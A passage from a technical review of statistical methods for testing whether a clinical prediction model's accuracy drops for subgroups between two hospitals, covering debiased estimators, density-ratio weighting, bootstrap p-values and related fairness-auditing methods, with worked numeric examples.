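Neither of the 2026 methods provides a significance test for the group it returns. Xu and Vreeken describe their groups as hypotheses that need outside validation. Yang and colleagues score each group on records that the search did not use, which keeps the search from inflating the score, but they do not calculate how often a group with no real difference would score as high. Their significance tests only compare search methods. Singh and colleagues cite a rule-based search by von Zahn, Hinz and Feuerriegel (2023) that looks for unfair treatment and does test the groups it finds, using a chi-squared test. They object that it covers only certain definitions of fairness and relies on parametric assumptions.

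An analyst can add a test to any of these searches by splitting the data. The search produces a rule from the training records, and the analyst then compares the two sets of test records on their error rates for people who fit the rule. The same check would work for the if-then summary of a SHIFT detector, so that the hospital tests the group it can describe. Testing the total drop in accuracy requires only counts of patients and errors. Separating covariate shift from outcome shift also requires hospital A's error rates for hospital B's patients, which a learned model has to estimate. If those estimates are wrong, the test can raise a false alarm even though the analyst chose the group on separate data.

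## Correcting the bias that learned models bring into the test

The outcome test uses the learned model Ẑ0 to estimate the error rate that hospital B's patients would have had in hospital A. Statisticians call Ẑ0 a nuisance model because the analyst needs it only for the test. Sample splitting keeps the test records from influencing Ẑ0, but Ẑ0 can still be inaccurate.

Errors in Ẑ0 may not average out within the group, because SHIFT also uses Ẑ0 to choose the group. The detector marks people for whom Ẑ1(x) − Ẑ0(x) exceeds the tolerance, so it tends to pick people whose source error rate Ẑ0 underestimates. Suppose nobody's accuracy has changed and Ẑ1 is exactly right, but Ẑ0 is 6 points too low for half of all patients and 6 points too high for the rest. With a tolerance of 5 points, the detector marks the first half, and those patients appear to have lost 6 points of accuracy. With enough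 test records, the analyst will almost certainly raise a false alarm, even though Ẑ0 is right on average.

### The plug-in estimate and its bias

The detector, h, is fixed before the test, with h(x) equal to 1 for people it marks and 0 for everyone else. The quantity to estimate is the marked group's expected exceedance,

E1[(loss − Z0(X) − τ) × h(X)].

The observed loss takes the place of Z1(x) here, so the test itself does not need a model of hospital B's error rates. The plug-in estimator replaces Z0 with Ẑ0 and averages over the target test records:

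target average of (loss − Ẑ0(x) − τ) × h(x).

The estimate's bias is E1[(Z0(X) − Ẑ0(X)) × h(X)]. If Ẑ0 is 3 points too low for everyone in the group, the group's drop looks 3 points larger than it is.

Flexible learning methods make such errors partly because of regularization, the smoothing of estimates to avoid fitting chance patterns. Regularization usually improves predictions overall, but it can pull the estimates for unusual patients toward those for typical ones. The errors shrink as the training data grow, but usually more slowly than the sampling error of an average, which is proportional to 1/√n for n records. Feng and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper on decomposing performance gaps that this slower rate generally makes plug-in estimators unusable for confidence intervals. In their simulations, as the data grew, the share of 90% intervals that contained the true value approached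 90% for corrected estimators but not for plug-in ones.

### Using source records to correct the estimate

Hospital A's test records contain information about the errors in Ẑ0. Each has an observed loss and an estimate Ẑ0(x), and the difference between them is a residual. Among source patients with features x, the residuals average Z0(x) − Ẑ0(x), which is exactly the error in Ẑ0 for such patients. Hospital A has a different mix of patients, so the analyst weights each residual by the density ratio π(x) = p1(x) / p0(x), which gives

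E0[π(X) × (loss − Ẑ0(X)) × h(X)] = E1[(Z0(X) − Ẑ0(X)) × h(X)].

The right-hand side is the bias of the plug-in estimator. The analyst can therefore estimate the left-hand side from hospital A's test records and subtract it. The true density ratio is unknown, so a second nuisance model, π̂, takes its place. The corrected estimate is

target average of (loss − Ẑ0 − τ) × h − source average of π̂ × (loss − Ẑ0) × h.

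Statisticians call this a one-step or debiased estimator. To find the bias that remains, subtract the expected correction from the original bias:

E1[(Z0 − Ẑ0) × h] − E0[π̂ × (Z0 − Ẑ0) × h] = E0[(π − π̂) × (Z0 − Ẑ0) × h].

The remaining bias is the average product of the two models' errors, so it is zero if either model is exactly right. This property is called double robustness. Small errors in one model also have almost no effect when the other is nearly right, which is called Neyman orthogonality.

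Suppose the model's error rate in hospital A is 15% for everyone in the group, but Ẑ0 estimates it as 12%. The group is equally common in both hospitals, so the true density ratio is 1, but π̂ estimates it as 0.9. The source residuals average 3 points, and the weights reduce the correction to 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points. The bias falls from 3 points to 0.3, or 10% of its original size.

The table shows how this affects the rate of false alarms. The group's true error rate rises by 5 points, from 15% to 20%. That rise exactly equals the tolerance, so a valid test at the 5% level should raise an alarm 5% of the time.

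| Group members in each set of test records | False alarms, plug-in test | False alarms, corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 7% |
| 10,000 | Over 99% | 14% |
| 100,000 | Over 99% | 58% |

More test records make the problem worse because they reduce the sampling error but not the bias. With enough records, even the corrected test fails if the nuisance models never improve. In practice, a hospital with more data can also train better nuisance models, but the corrected test works only if they improve fast enough.

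The correction can add bias when both models have large errors for the same people, because the product of their errors can have a large average even when each error averages zero. Suppose older and younger patients each make up half of the group in both hospitals, and Ẑ0 is 10 points too low for older patients and 10 points too high for younger ones. These errors cancel, so the plug-in bias is zero. But if π̂ is 30% too low for older patients and 30% too high for younger ones, the corrected estimate has a bias of 0.3 × 10 = 3 points.

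The covariate test needs the same correction with the opposite sign, because the covariate part adds the estimated source loss of hospital B's patients, while the outcome part subtracts it. If that estimate is 3 points too low, the outcome part is 3 points too high and the covariate part is 3 points too low. The same error can therefore cause a false alarm in the outcome test and hide a real drop in the covariate test.

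The formula for the corrected outcome estimate follows Feng and colleagues, who write it for the whole population. Singh and colleagues describe the formula for SHIFT's first stage only as a special case of their second-stage formula, with an empty set of variables. Taken literally, that special case compares hospital B's losses with a recalibrated version of hospital A's risks, and recalibration could absorb some of the outcome shift that the first stage is meant to detect.

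### Where the method comes from

The correction comes from research on treatment effects. If the move to hospital B is the treatment and the model's loss is the outcome, the outcome part is the average effect on the treated, here hospital B's patients. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2017), in *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects*, show how to estimate such effects with learned nuisance models. The general theory appeared in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016), which the *Econometrics Journal* published in 2018 under a slightly different title. Singh and colleagues refer readers to Kennedy's review *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* for details on fitting nuisance models.

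According to *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025), double machine learning relies on orthogonality and on separate data for training and estimation. Orthogonality limits the harm from regularization, and separate data prevents a model that has memorized its training records from looking too accurate. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) applies both to inequality between groups.

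Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, use such a correction to estimate a model's average loss in a hospital that has no outcomes yet. They assume that outcomes have not changed for people with the same features, so they estimate E1[Z0], the same quantity that SHIFT's covariate test needs for a group. Their method also handles source data in which only some patients have a recorded outcome, for example because doctors ordered a laboratory test only for those patients.

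Ulichney and Coston tested the corrected estimator on records from US intensive care units, using real patient features but simulated outcomes so that they knew the true loss. They trained a model at one hospital and evaluated it for three others with different mixes of age, race and ethnicity. The corrected estimator had the least bias at all three, while reweighting the source losses alone gave substantial bias. The corrected estimator's total error, which also includes random variation, was among the lowest, but at one hospital the results were too uncertain to rank the methods. When they simulated outcome shift, which their method assumes does not occur, every estimator became more biased.

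### What the correction requires

The guarantee for the corrected estimate depends on three conditions:

- Both nuisance models are consistent, so Ẑ0 approaches Z0 and π̂ approaches π as the training data grow.
- The product of their errors shrinks faster than sampling error. In symbols, E0[(π̂ − π) × (Ẑ0 − Z0) × h] = o_p(n^(−1/2)), which means that the left-hand side becomes negligible compared with 1/√n.
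- The source and target overlap, so p0(x) > 0 whenever p1(x) > 0.

The second condition holds if the typical error of each model shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). With 16 times as much data, sampling error falls to a quarter, so it is enough for each model's error to fall to less than half. If one model's error shrinks faster than this, the other's can shrink more slowly. For example, if the error in π̂ shrinks like n^(−0.4), the error in Ẑ0 only has to shrink faster than n^(−0.1).

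Consistency fails if the learning method cannot represent the true function. A logistic regression on the raw features, for example, gives the right density ratio only if the logarithm of that ratio is a linear function of the features. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, the variance of a normally distributed feature falls from 2 to 1, so the logarithm of its density ratio is curved. For the density ratio, they use cross-validation to choose between logistic regression and a calibrated random forest, which can learn such a curve. For Ẑ0, they use it to choose among logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting. Cross-validation picks the best of these candidates, but even the best may not be good enough.

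The rate condition is hardest to meet with many features. For a function with two bounded derivatives and d continuous features, the fastest rate that any learning method can guarantee is n^(−2/(4 + d)). With three features this is about n^(−0.29), which is fast enough, but with four it is exactly n^(−1/4), which is slightly too slow. With the insurance study's 34 features it is n^(−1/19), and halving the error would take about 520,000 times as much data. Real models can learn much faster than these worst cases, since many of the insurance features are yes/no and the error rate may depend mainly on a few of them. But *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* notes that only coarse rates are known for many promising learning methods, and an analyst cannot confirm the rate from a single dataset.

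Having many features also makes extreme density ratios more common, because small differences between the two populations add up. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, and each feature's mean differs by 0.3 standard deviations between the populations. By a common approximation, 1,000 weighted source records then give about as much precision as 914 equally weighted records if there is one feature, but only 47 if there are 34 features. The correction becomes noisy even if the analyst knows the true ratios. Singh and colleagues also applied SHIFT's first-stage tests to comments represented by 768 numbers each, where both problems could be severe.

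### Estimating and limiting the density ratio

To estimate density ratios, Singh and colleagues pool the source and target records and train a classifier to predict which dataset a record came from. If the datasets are the same size and the classifier gives a certain kind of patient a 75% chance of coming from the target, the odds are 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, so such patients are three times as common in the target. If the sizes differ, the analyst must divide the odds by the ratio of target size to source size. The insurance study had 3,166 source records and 12,000 target records, so a classifier that found no difference between the datasets would give every record odds of about 3.8. Dividing by 12,000 / 3,166 gives the correct ratio of 1.

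The overlap condition allows p0(x) to be very small, which can make the density ratio very large. Feng and colleagues, like Ulichney and Coston, therefore make the stronger assumption that the ratio has an upper limit. Singh and colleagues do not list this assumption, but they clip the classifier's probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999. For datasets of equal size, this keeps the estimated ratio between about 0.001 and 999.

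Clipping reduces random variation but can add bias. Suppose a group is equally large in both hospitals, and one kind of patient makes up 5% of it in hospital B but only 0.1% in hospital A. The density ratio for these patients is 50. Among 1,000 group members in hospital A's test records, about one is such a patient. Without clipping, whether the model is right or wrong for that patient changes the estimated drop by 50 / 1,000, or 5 percentage points.

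Capping the ratio at 10 would reduce this effect to 1 point, but the correction would then remove only a fifth of any error in Ẑ0 for these patients. If Ẑ0 is 20 points too low for them, a bias of 0.05 × 20 × 0.8 = 0.8 points remains in the group's estimated drop. Such errors are likely because Ẑ0 is trained on few similar patients. SHIFT's limit of 999 would leave a ratio of 50 unchanged, so the result could still depend heavily on one patient. An analyst should therefore check what share of the total weight comes from the few largest ratios before trusting the p-value.

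### From the corrected estimate to a p-value

In their proof, Singh and colleagues divide the error of the corrected estimate into three parts. The first is the ordinary sampling error that would remain if the analyst knew both nuisance functions exactly. The second is the extra random variation from using learned models instead. Because the models are fitted on separate data, this variation becomes negligible if they are consistent. The third is the product of the models' errors, which becomes negligible under the rate condition. That leaves the ordinary sampling error, which is approximately normal in large samples by the central limit theorem, so the analyst can use a standard test.

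Suppose each hospital's test records include 200 members of a marked group. In hospital A the model is wrong for 30 of the 200 (15%), and in hospital B it is wrong for 44 of the 200 (22%). As before, Ẑ0 is 12% and π̂ is 0.9 for everyone in the group, and the tolerance is 5 points.

| | Plug-in test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated drop | 22 − 12 = 10 points | 10 − 2.7 = 7.3 points |
| Amount above the tolerance | 5 points | 2.3 points |
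| Standard error | 2.9 points | 3.7 points |
| p-value | 0.04 | 0.27 |

The plug-in test raises an alarm, but the corrected test does not, because its estimate is lower and its standard error is larger. The standard error is larger because it includes the sampling error in hospital A's records, which the plug-in calculation leaves out by treating Ẑ0 as the true value.

SHIFT calculates its p-value with the Gaussian multiplier bootstrap, which does not require retraining any models. The analyst works out how much each test record contributes to the estimate and subtracts the average contribution, so that the contributions center on zero. The computer then multiplies each centered contribution by its own random draw from a standard normal distribution and averages the results. Repeating this step with new draws simulates how far chance could move the estimate if the true drop were exactly at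 the tolerance. The p-value is the share of simulated values that exceed the observed estimate. In the example, the simulated values have a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, and about 27% of them exceed the observed estimate of 2.3 points.

With one detector, the bootstrap gives essentially the same answer as the normal calculation. It is more useful with several detectors, because the analyst can apply the same random numbers to all of them and record the highest value in each repetition. The resulting p-value accounts for the choice among detectors and the overlap between their groups. However, the bootstrap does not correct for bias. It treats the nuisance models as fixed and centers the simulated values on zero, so a very small p-value can mean that both nuisance models are wrong.

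A single split leaves half the records out of the test. Cross-fitting uses them all by rotating the parts, as in the cross-validated version of the strong-calibration test, and averaging the results. Singh and colleagues describe SHIFT with a single split but say that it extends easily to cross-fitting. Each part then gets its own detector, so the average covers several different groups. The logic of the test still holds, because if no allowed group has lost more than the tolerance, no average over allowed groups can exceed it, but an alarm would not identify a single group.

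An analyst who wants a single group could learn the detector from one part of the data and cross-fit only the nuisance models on the rest. The test would then use a different Ẑ0 from the one used to choose the group, so chance errors in the earlier model would no longer carry over to the test. Two models of the same kind could still share systematic errors.

### When the true value is zero

Debiasing does not guarantee a valid test for every quantity. Some methods measure variable importance, the amount of variation in performance changes that a variable explains. A variable that explains nothing has an importance of zero, the lowest possible value. Singh and colleagues point out that the usual normal approximation fails there, because the first-order part of the estimate's random variation disappears. In their simulations, confidence intervals from a method called TE-VIM contained the true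 importance much less often than they should as that importance approached zero. They say other methods have the same problem, including the one in their own 2024 paper.

The same thing happens with a simpler quantity, the square of an average. If the true average is zero, the square of the sample average tends to be slightly too large, and subtracting the variance of the sample average removes this bias. The usual standard error for a square is proportional to the size of the sample average, so the interval becomes very narrow when the sample average is close to zero. The corrected estimate is then slightly negative, and the whole interval can lie below zero. As a result, a 95% interval misses the true value of zero about 19% of the time, however large the sample.

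SHIFT avoids this by testing the average drop in a fixed group against the tolerance. A group's accuracy can rise or fall, so neither zero nor the tolerance is at the edge of the possible range. Even when the true drop equals the tolerance, the model gets some predictions right and others wrong, so the estimate keeps its ordinary random variation. The exception is when the detector marks nobody, which leaves no group to test. In that case, the analyst should not raise an alarm.

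### A dispute over an earlier debiased estimator

Researchers can also disagree about whether an estimator is debiased. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) estimates the average loss for the worst-off share of a population when some variables change and the distribution of others stays fixed. For example, doctors might order different laboratory tests for the same population of patients. The estimator uses one nuisance model for the conditional loss and another for the cutoff above which a person belongs to the worst-off share. It adds a correction based on the residuals of people above the cutoff.

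Li and colleagues argue that this does not correct for errors in the cutoff. They write that "as far as we can tell" the earlier proof is incorrect and the earlier estimator "does not appear debiased". One objection is that the proof relies on a theorem about optimization, although the formula contains no optimization. Their own estimator uses a similar residual term but recomputes the best cutoff for the main part of the estimate on the test records.

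A short calculation suggests that the formula itself may be sound. Let μ be the conditional loss, η the cutoff and s the worst-off share. In the simplest case, with no variables held fixed, the main part of the estimate is

η + E[max(μ − η, 0)] / s.

If the model of μ is exact, the residuals average zero at any cutoff, so only the main part depends on η. Raising η by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and reduces the second term by that amount times the share of people above the cutoff, divided by s. At the correct cutoff, that share is s, so the two changes cancel. Small errors in μ also cancel between the main part and the residual term. Small errors in either model therefore have no first-order effect, provided that few people have a conditional loss almost exactly at the cutoff. This supports the formula but does not resolve Li and colleagues' objections to the proof.

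Estimating the cutoff also makes the conditions stricter. Li and colleagues' guarantee requires the conditional-loss model's largest error across all kinds of people to shrink faster than n^(−1/3). SHIFT chooses its group before the test begins, so it has no cutoff to estimate from the test records and needs only the weaker condition on the product of errors.

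## What the guarantees on false alarms and power cover

SHIFT's false-alarm guarantee applies to each test separately, and only in large samples. If a test's null hypothesis is true and the learned models meet the conditions on consistency, rates and overlap, then

lim sup P(p-value ≤ α) ≤ α

as the number of test records grows, where α is the significance level. In words, the probability of a false alarm cannot stay above α by any fixed amount once there are enough data.

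Singh and colleagues prove this for a single detector chosen before the test. In large samples, the corrected estimate varies approximately normally around the marked group's true excess, which is its average drop minus the tolerance. Under the null hypothesis, no allowed group has an excess above zero, so the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero at most about 5% of the time. The rate reaches 5% only if the group's drop equals the tolerance. Suppose a group has 1,000 members in each dataset, its error rate rises from 15% to 18%, and the tolerance is 5 points. A direct comparison of the two error rates raises a false alarm about 0.2% of the time.

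The theorem gives no sample size at which the false-alarm rate gets close to 5%, because that size depends on the data. Suppose the model is wrong for 5% of a group in hospital A and 10% in hospital B, and the tolerance is again 5 points. Hospital B has so many records that its error rate is practically exact, but hospital A has only 25 test records from the group. The model has a 28% chance of being right on all 25. If it is, the observed rise is 10 points, and the test estimates hospital A's sampling error as zero because the 25 losses are identical. The test therefore raises a false alarm 28% of the time.

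With 100 source records the rate falls to 12%, and with 1,000 to 6%. But if the error rates were 0.5% and 5.5%, the rate would still be 12% with 1,000. The multiplier bootstrap does not solve this problem, because it takes its variation from the same records. An analyst should therefore count both the members of the marked group and the errors in its source records.

### Several tests, and tests repeated over time

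SHIFT runs two first-stage tests. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 10%. This can happen if the tolerance is zero and nothing has changed between the hospitals, because both null hypotheses are then true exactly at their boundaries. An analyst who wants a 5% limit for the pair can run each test at 2.5%. In the earlier example of a 10-point drop with 100 group members in each dataset, this lowers the power from 23% to 14%. Reaching 80% power then takes about 990 members per dataset instead of 780.

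Repeating a test as new patients arrive raises the chance of a false alarm. If a hospital tests new records once a month, each time with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the group's drop always equals the tolerance, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Dividing the 5% among the twelve tests keeps the yearly chance at or below 5%, but each test then needs about 1,530 group members in each dataset for 80% power.

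Podkopaev and Ramdas's method lets an analyst check average loss as often as they like. It can also monitor a subgroup if the analyst fixes the detector first and then counts only later patients whom the detector marks. The method will miss a drop in any other group, and it tests the total drop without separating covariate shift from outcome shift.

To search for new groups along the way, an analyst can use an approach that statisticians call testing by betting. The analyst starts with a score of 1. Each time the current detector marks a new patient, the analyst multiplies the score by

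1 + (loss − Z0(x) − τ).

If Z0(x) is 15% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, a wrong prediction multiplies the score by 1.8 and a correct one multiplies it by 0.8. When the true error rate is 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the score then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the true error rate is 35%, the score typically reaches 20 after about 50 marked patients.

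The guarantee holds even if the detector changes after every patient, as long as the analyst trains it only on earlier patients and it always marks a group of at least the minimum size. But the guarantee requires the exact value of Z0(x). An analyst who estimated Z0(x) from hospital A's records would also have to allow for the error in that estimate, which does not shrink as hospital B's patients accumulate.

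### What an alarm establishes about the group

An alarm is evidence that the kind of shift tested has lowered the model's accuracy for some group by more than the tolerance. The marked group is the best candidate, but its average loss can hide large differences between patients. If accuracy fell by 20 points on average in that group, it may have fallen by 20 points for every patient, or by 40 for half of them and not at all for the rest. The detector may also have missed other affected patients. A hospital needs more evidence than the alarm before it warns individual patients or stops using the model for them.

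### When power tends to one

Singh and colleagues also state that the power of their tests tends to one as the data grow. For a marked group, the power of a test at the 5% level is approximately

Φ(excess / standard error − 1.645),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so if the excess stays fixed above zero, the power approaches 100%. This does not help with drops that are barely detectable at the sample size a hospital has. A group whose excess equals one standard error gives a power of 26%, whether that standard error is 5 points or 0.5.

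The formula uses the excess of the group that the detector marks, so the guarantee holds only if the detector converges to a group with a true excess. For outcome shift, accurate learned models are enough to ensure this. If the null hypothesis is false, some group's average rise in loss exceeds the tolerance, so the rises of some of its members must exceed it too. As the estimates Ẑ0 and Ẑ1 improve, the detector comes closer to marking exactly the people whose rises exceed the tolerance, and their average excess is positive.

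A detector can miss a loss of accuracy, however much data the hospital collects, if the detector's own model cannot represent the change. Suppose the original model predicts that nobody will be readmitted, so its error rate equals the readmission rate. In hospital A, that rate is 20% for every kind of patient. Two independent features, X1 and X2, are each "yes" for half of all patients. In hospital B, the readmission rate is 35% for patients whose two values differ and 5% for those whose values match, so the error rate has risen by 15 points for half of all patients. Yet 20% of patients are still readmitted at each value of X1 and each value of X2. A logistic regression without a term for the combination therefore estimates a 20% risk for everyone, and the detector marks nobody, whereas a random forest can learn the combination.

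### Why no search can promise to find every group

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing a rich class of groups is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning. This means finding a rule that predicts labels somewhat better than chance whenever some rule in a given class can, without assuming that any rule fits perfectly. If we label each person by whether the model made an error, a group with an unusually high error rate, weighted by the group's size, gives a rule that helps predict those labels.

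This learning problem is hard even for simple classes, such as groups defined by a list of required yes/no features or by a cutoff on a weighted sum of features. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time for some populations. Collecting more records does not remove this difficulty, because it is computational. But Kearns and colleagues also conclude that methods that usually work for learning should usually work for auditing too.

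SHIFT's outcome test marks everyone whose estimated rise exceeds the tolerance, so it doesn't have to search through a list of rules. It does have to learn Z0 and Z1, which can be just as hard. Learning them poorly reduces the test's power but does not add false alarms.

### Bounds that hold for many groups at once

An analyst who can describe the possible groups in advance can get a separate result for each. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, define a group's disparity as its average loss, or another performance measure, minus a target value such as the average for the whole population. They calculate a bound on every group's disparity, and as the sample grows, the probability that all the bounds are correct approaches a chosen level, such as 95%. The analyst can therefore choose which group to discuss after seeing the bounds.

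The method uses the bootstrap, which draws new datasets from the existing records with replacement. For each new dataset, the computer finds how far the estimates have moved from their original values and records the largest movement in any group. Without adjustment, this would nearly always come from a group of one or two people. Cherian and Candès therefore multiply each movement by the square of the group's share, using the share in the original data once and the share in the new dataset once. If t is the value that only 5% of the largest movements exceed, the lower bound for a group is

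estimated disparity − t / share².

This margin is 100 times as wide for a group with 5% of the records as for one with 50%, which makes it too wide to be useful for most small groups. A second version rescales the movements so that the margin is proportional to 1/√share, as in an ordinary confidence interval. This reduces the ratio from 100 to 3.2, but the bounds for the largest groups become less precise. The rescaling stops at a minimum share, 1% in the paper's examples, and below that the margin again widens quickly.

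The guarantee requires a bounded loss that varies within at least one group, and a collection of groups with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points from which the groups can pick out every subset. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2, because an interval can pick out either of two points, both or neither, but cannot pick out the outer two of three points without the middle one. An infinite collection of groups can therefore meet the condition. The collection of all subgroups that SHIFT's hypotheses cover has an infinite VC dimension if any feature is continuous, so it does not.

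Cherian and Candès also issue yes/no certificates that a group's disparity is on the acceptable side of a limit. For these certificates, they control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false certificate. The table gives results from 200 simulated audits of a linear regression at each sample size. The groups are intervals of one feature, the loss is squared error, and the intended error rate is 10%.

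| Records | At least one false certificate, every group at the limit | At least one false certificate, noise varies by group | Share of acceptable groups certified, noise varies by group | At least one wrong bound, rescaled version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.5% | 10.5% | 14.5% | 16.0% |
| 200 | 14.5% | 10.5% | 26.8% | 19.0% |
| 400 | 17.0% | 10.0% | 41.1% | 15.5% |
| 800 | 12.5% | 7.5% | 56.2% | 11.5% |
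| 1,600 | 9.5% | 6.5% | 70.9% | 12.0% |

With 200 audits, chance alone would typically move a true rate of 10% by about 2 points, so 17% and 19% are well above what chance would explain. Certificates are more reliable when groups differ, because few groups then sit exactly at the limit. The bounds do not become conservative when groups differ, because they are meant to be wrong 10% of the time for any population. This makes them more informative but leaves less protection against a poor approximation in small samples.

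### Flags with a limited share of false alarms

A false certificate can leave people unprotected, whereas a false flag usually leads only to an unnecessary investigation. For flags, Cherian and Candès therefore control the false discovery rate instead, by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the groups' p-values. Their proof requires a finite list of groups, a target value known in advance, and group shares and loss variances that are not close to zero. The groups must also be disjoint unless the loss is always 0 or 1, in which case the results of overlapping groups depend on one another in a way that keeps the procedure valid.

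They tested the flags on models that predict whether people in California earn more than $50,000. The intended false discovery rate was 10%. In the setting that met all the conditions, the actual rate was 4.5% with 100 records. It stayed well below 10% at every sample size, and also in two settings that broke the conditions. On the COMPAS data, they flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. These included nearly every group of defendants under 25, so a comparison by race alone would have missed part of the problem.

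For an unlimited collection of groups, they suggest splitting the data, fitting a regression tree to one part, and using the other part to test the groups defined by the tree's leaves. This resembles SHIFT's procedure but gives a separate test result for each of several groups that people can describe.

None of these methods measures a drop in accuracy between two hospitals, because each compares all groups with the same target value rather than comparing each group with its own error rate in hospital A. To measure total drops, the analyst could resample each hospital's records separately and bootstrap all the differences together, giving little weight to groups that are rare in either hospital. Isolating outcome shift would be harder, because simultaneous bounds would require the product of the nuisance models' errors to be small in every group, whereas SHIFT requires this only in one marked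 group.

An extension by Cherian and Candès applies to covariate shift. It replaces groups with smooth weightings of the records, which can represent a change in the mix of patients. In a simulation with 1,000 records, they studied intervals meant to contain the true outcome 90% of the time. For a weighting concentrated on three separate ranges of the feature, their lower bound on how often the intervals did so was 84.0%. A hospital could use such bounds before moving a model to check how it might perform with older or sicker patients. But the bounds assume that the relationship between features and outcomes stays the same.

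### A faster audit with a weaker certificate

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for auditing several groups together. The method finds weights on the records that make every group's disparity zero at once and, as CEL does, measures how far from equal the weights have to be. For m groups, the test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom in large samples, so the method needs no resampling. In one set of simulations with ten groups and 4,000 records, the bootstrap took about 50 minutes, the main version of the new method took 28 minutes, and a version based on squared distances took about 2 seconds.

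They also report that the main version's 95% confidence regions contained the true disparities 94% to 95% of the time. The squared-distance version did about as well with two or five groups, but its coverage fell to about 91% with ten groups and 2,000 records. The bootstrap's coverage was between 89% and 93%. The comparison may be unfair to the bootstrap, because they took its critical value from Cherian and Candès's algorithm for one-sided lower bounds. Using such a value in both directions would reduce nominal 95% coverage to about 90%, close to the reported figures.

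Tang and colleagues certify a model as fair when this test fails to reject the hypothesis of no disparity, but failing to reject it is not evidence that disparities are small. Cherian and Candès certify a group only after rejecting the hypothesis that its disparity exceeds the limit.

The chi-squared result also requires that no group's equation be derivable from the other groups' equations. A list containing women, Black women and all other women breaks this condition under the hypothesis of no disparity, because the equation for women is the sum of the other two. The analyst would have to leave out one of the three. Tang and colleagues' method for flagging individual groups controls the false discovery rate only when the groups are disjoint and the target value is known.

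They state that the chi-squared result still holds if the analyst estimates the target value from the same data, which seems too general. If the only group is the whole population and the target is its average, the estimated disparity is always zero, so the statistic cannot follow a chi-squared distribution. In a comparison of two hospitals, the test would instead underestimate the variance. If a group has the same number of records and the same error rate in both hospitals, the variance of the difference is twice what the test assumes, and a two-sided test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about 17% of the time. To measure drops in accuracy between hospitals, the method would have to weight both hospitals' records and include the sampling error from each.

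### Groups in which every member passes a threshold

In drug trials, a doctor may want to know that a treatment works for each kind of patient in a group, not just on average. Müller, Bornkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven controlled subgroup selection in clinical trials*, select a set of feature combinations for which, with probability at least 1 − α, every expected outcome reaches a threshold. This is a much stronger guarantee than one about the average outcome. It also holds under covariate shift, because it applies to each combination separately, however common that combination is.

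Such a strong guarantee needs strong assumptions. Müller and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Reeve and colleagues that, with continuous features, a method valid for all distributions will select almost nobody in many cases. Müller and colleagues therefore offer two methods that assume more. One assumes a generalized linear model, such as a logistic regression, and selects people for whom a simultaneous lower confidence band is above the threshold. The other assumes only that the expected outcome consistently rises or consistently falls as each feature increases, and that the direction is known.

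With one feature, the second method first tests the patient with the highest value, using the outcomes of the nearest patients at or below that value. Suppose the threshold is a 50% chance of avoiding a side effect, and α is 10%. The patient passes if the nearest 5 patients all avoided the side effect, or 8 of the nearest 9, or 64 of the nearest 100. The analyst then removes that patient, tests the one with the next-highest value, and stops at the first failure. The analyst doesn't need to correct for the number of patients, because selecting anyone wrongly requires wrongly passing the first patient who is truly below the threshold, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

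Because Müller and colleagues extend their methods to treatment effects, their methods come closest of these approaches to comparing two hospitals. With the move to hospital B as the treatment and the model's loss as the outcome, the method would select only patients for whom the model had lost more accuracy than the tolerance. It uses a doubly robust calculation to replace each loss with an estimate of the effect on that patient. This requires that every kind of patient at either hospital had some chance of being treated at the other.

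The known-direction assumption may be reasonable for one or two features, for example if the loss of accuracy can only increase with age, but it would be very hard to defend for the 34 features of the insurance study. A 0-or-1 loss also causes a problem for one of the methods for continuous outcomes, which tests the median. The median equals the average if the distribution is symmetric. Suppose the error rate rises from 15% to 17%, the two datasets are the same size, and the learned models are exact. The estimated effects average 2 points, but their median is 32 points, so with enough data the test would select patients whose true rise is well within a 5-point tolerance. A hospital would need a version for bounded outcomes that tests the average.

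Müller and colleagues also criticize finding a group on one part of the data and confirming it on another, because this leaves fewer records for the confirmation, and the analyst has no group if the confirmation fails. SHIFT splits the data this way despite these drawbacks so that it can use flexible models without assuming a direction or a formula.

### Monitoring groups chosen during training

DriftInspector, a tool by Giobergia and colleagues, compares each group's accuracy in two sets of records and identifies the groups in its output. The groups are all the combinations of feature values that each cover at least a minimum share of the training data. With a minimum of 1%, the Adult dataset of census records had 192,099 overlapping groups. For each group, the tool divides the change in accuracy by its approximate standard error and raises an alarm if the absolute value of the result exceeds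 5.

The threshold of 5 was chosen because it worked well in experiments, without a proof of its error rate. A rough calculation suggests that it is sensible. If every statistic were normal and no group had changed, each group would have about a 1 in 1.7 million chance of exceeding 5. Across 192,099 groups, the chance of any false alarm in one comparison would then be at most 11%. A Bonferroni correction at the 5% level would require a threshold of about 5.15. However, the smallest groups in these experiments have only about 40 members in each set of records, too few to trust the normal approximation so far from the average.

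The observed false-alarm rates were 1.6% on Adult and zero on a dataset of celebrity photographs, but 10% and 45% on two of four synthetic datasets. When Giobergia and colleagues changed the labels for one group in the Adult data, DriftInspector missed the change 15% of the time on average, while methods that track only overall accuracy missed it at least 25% of the time.

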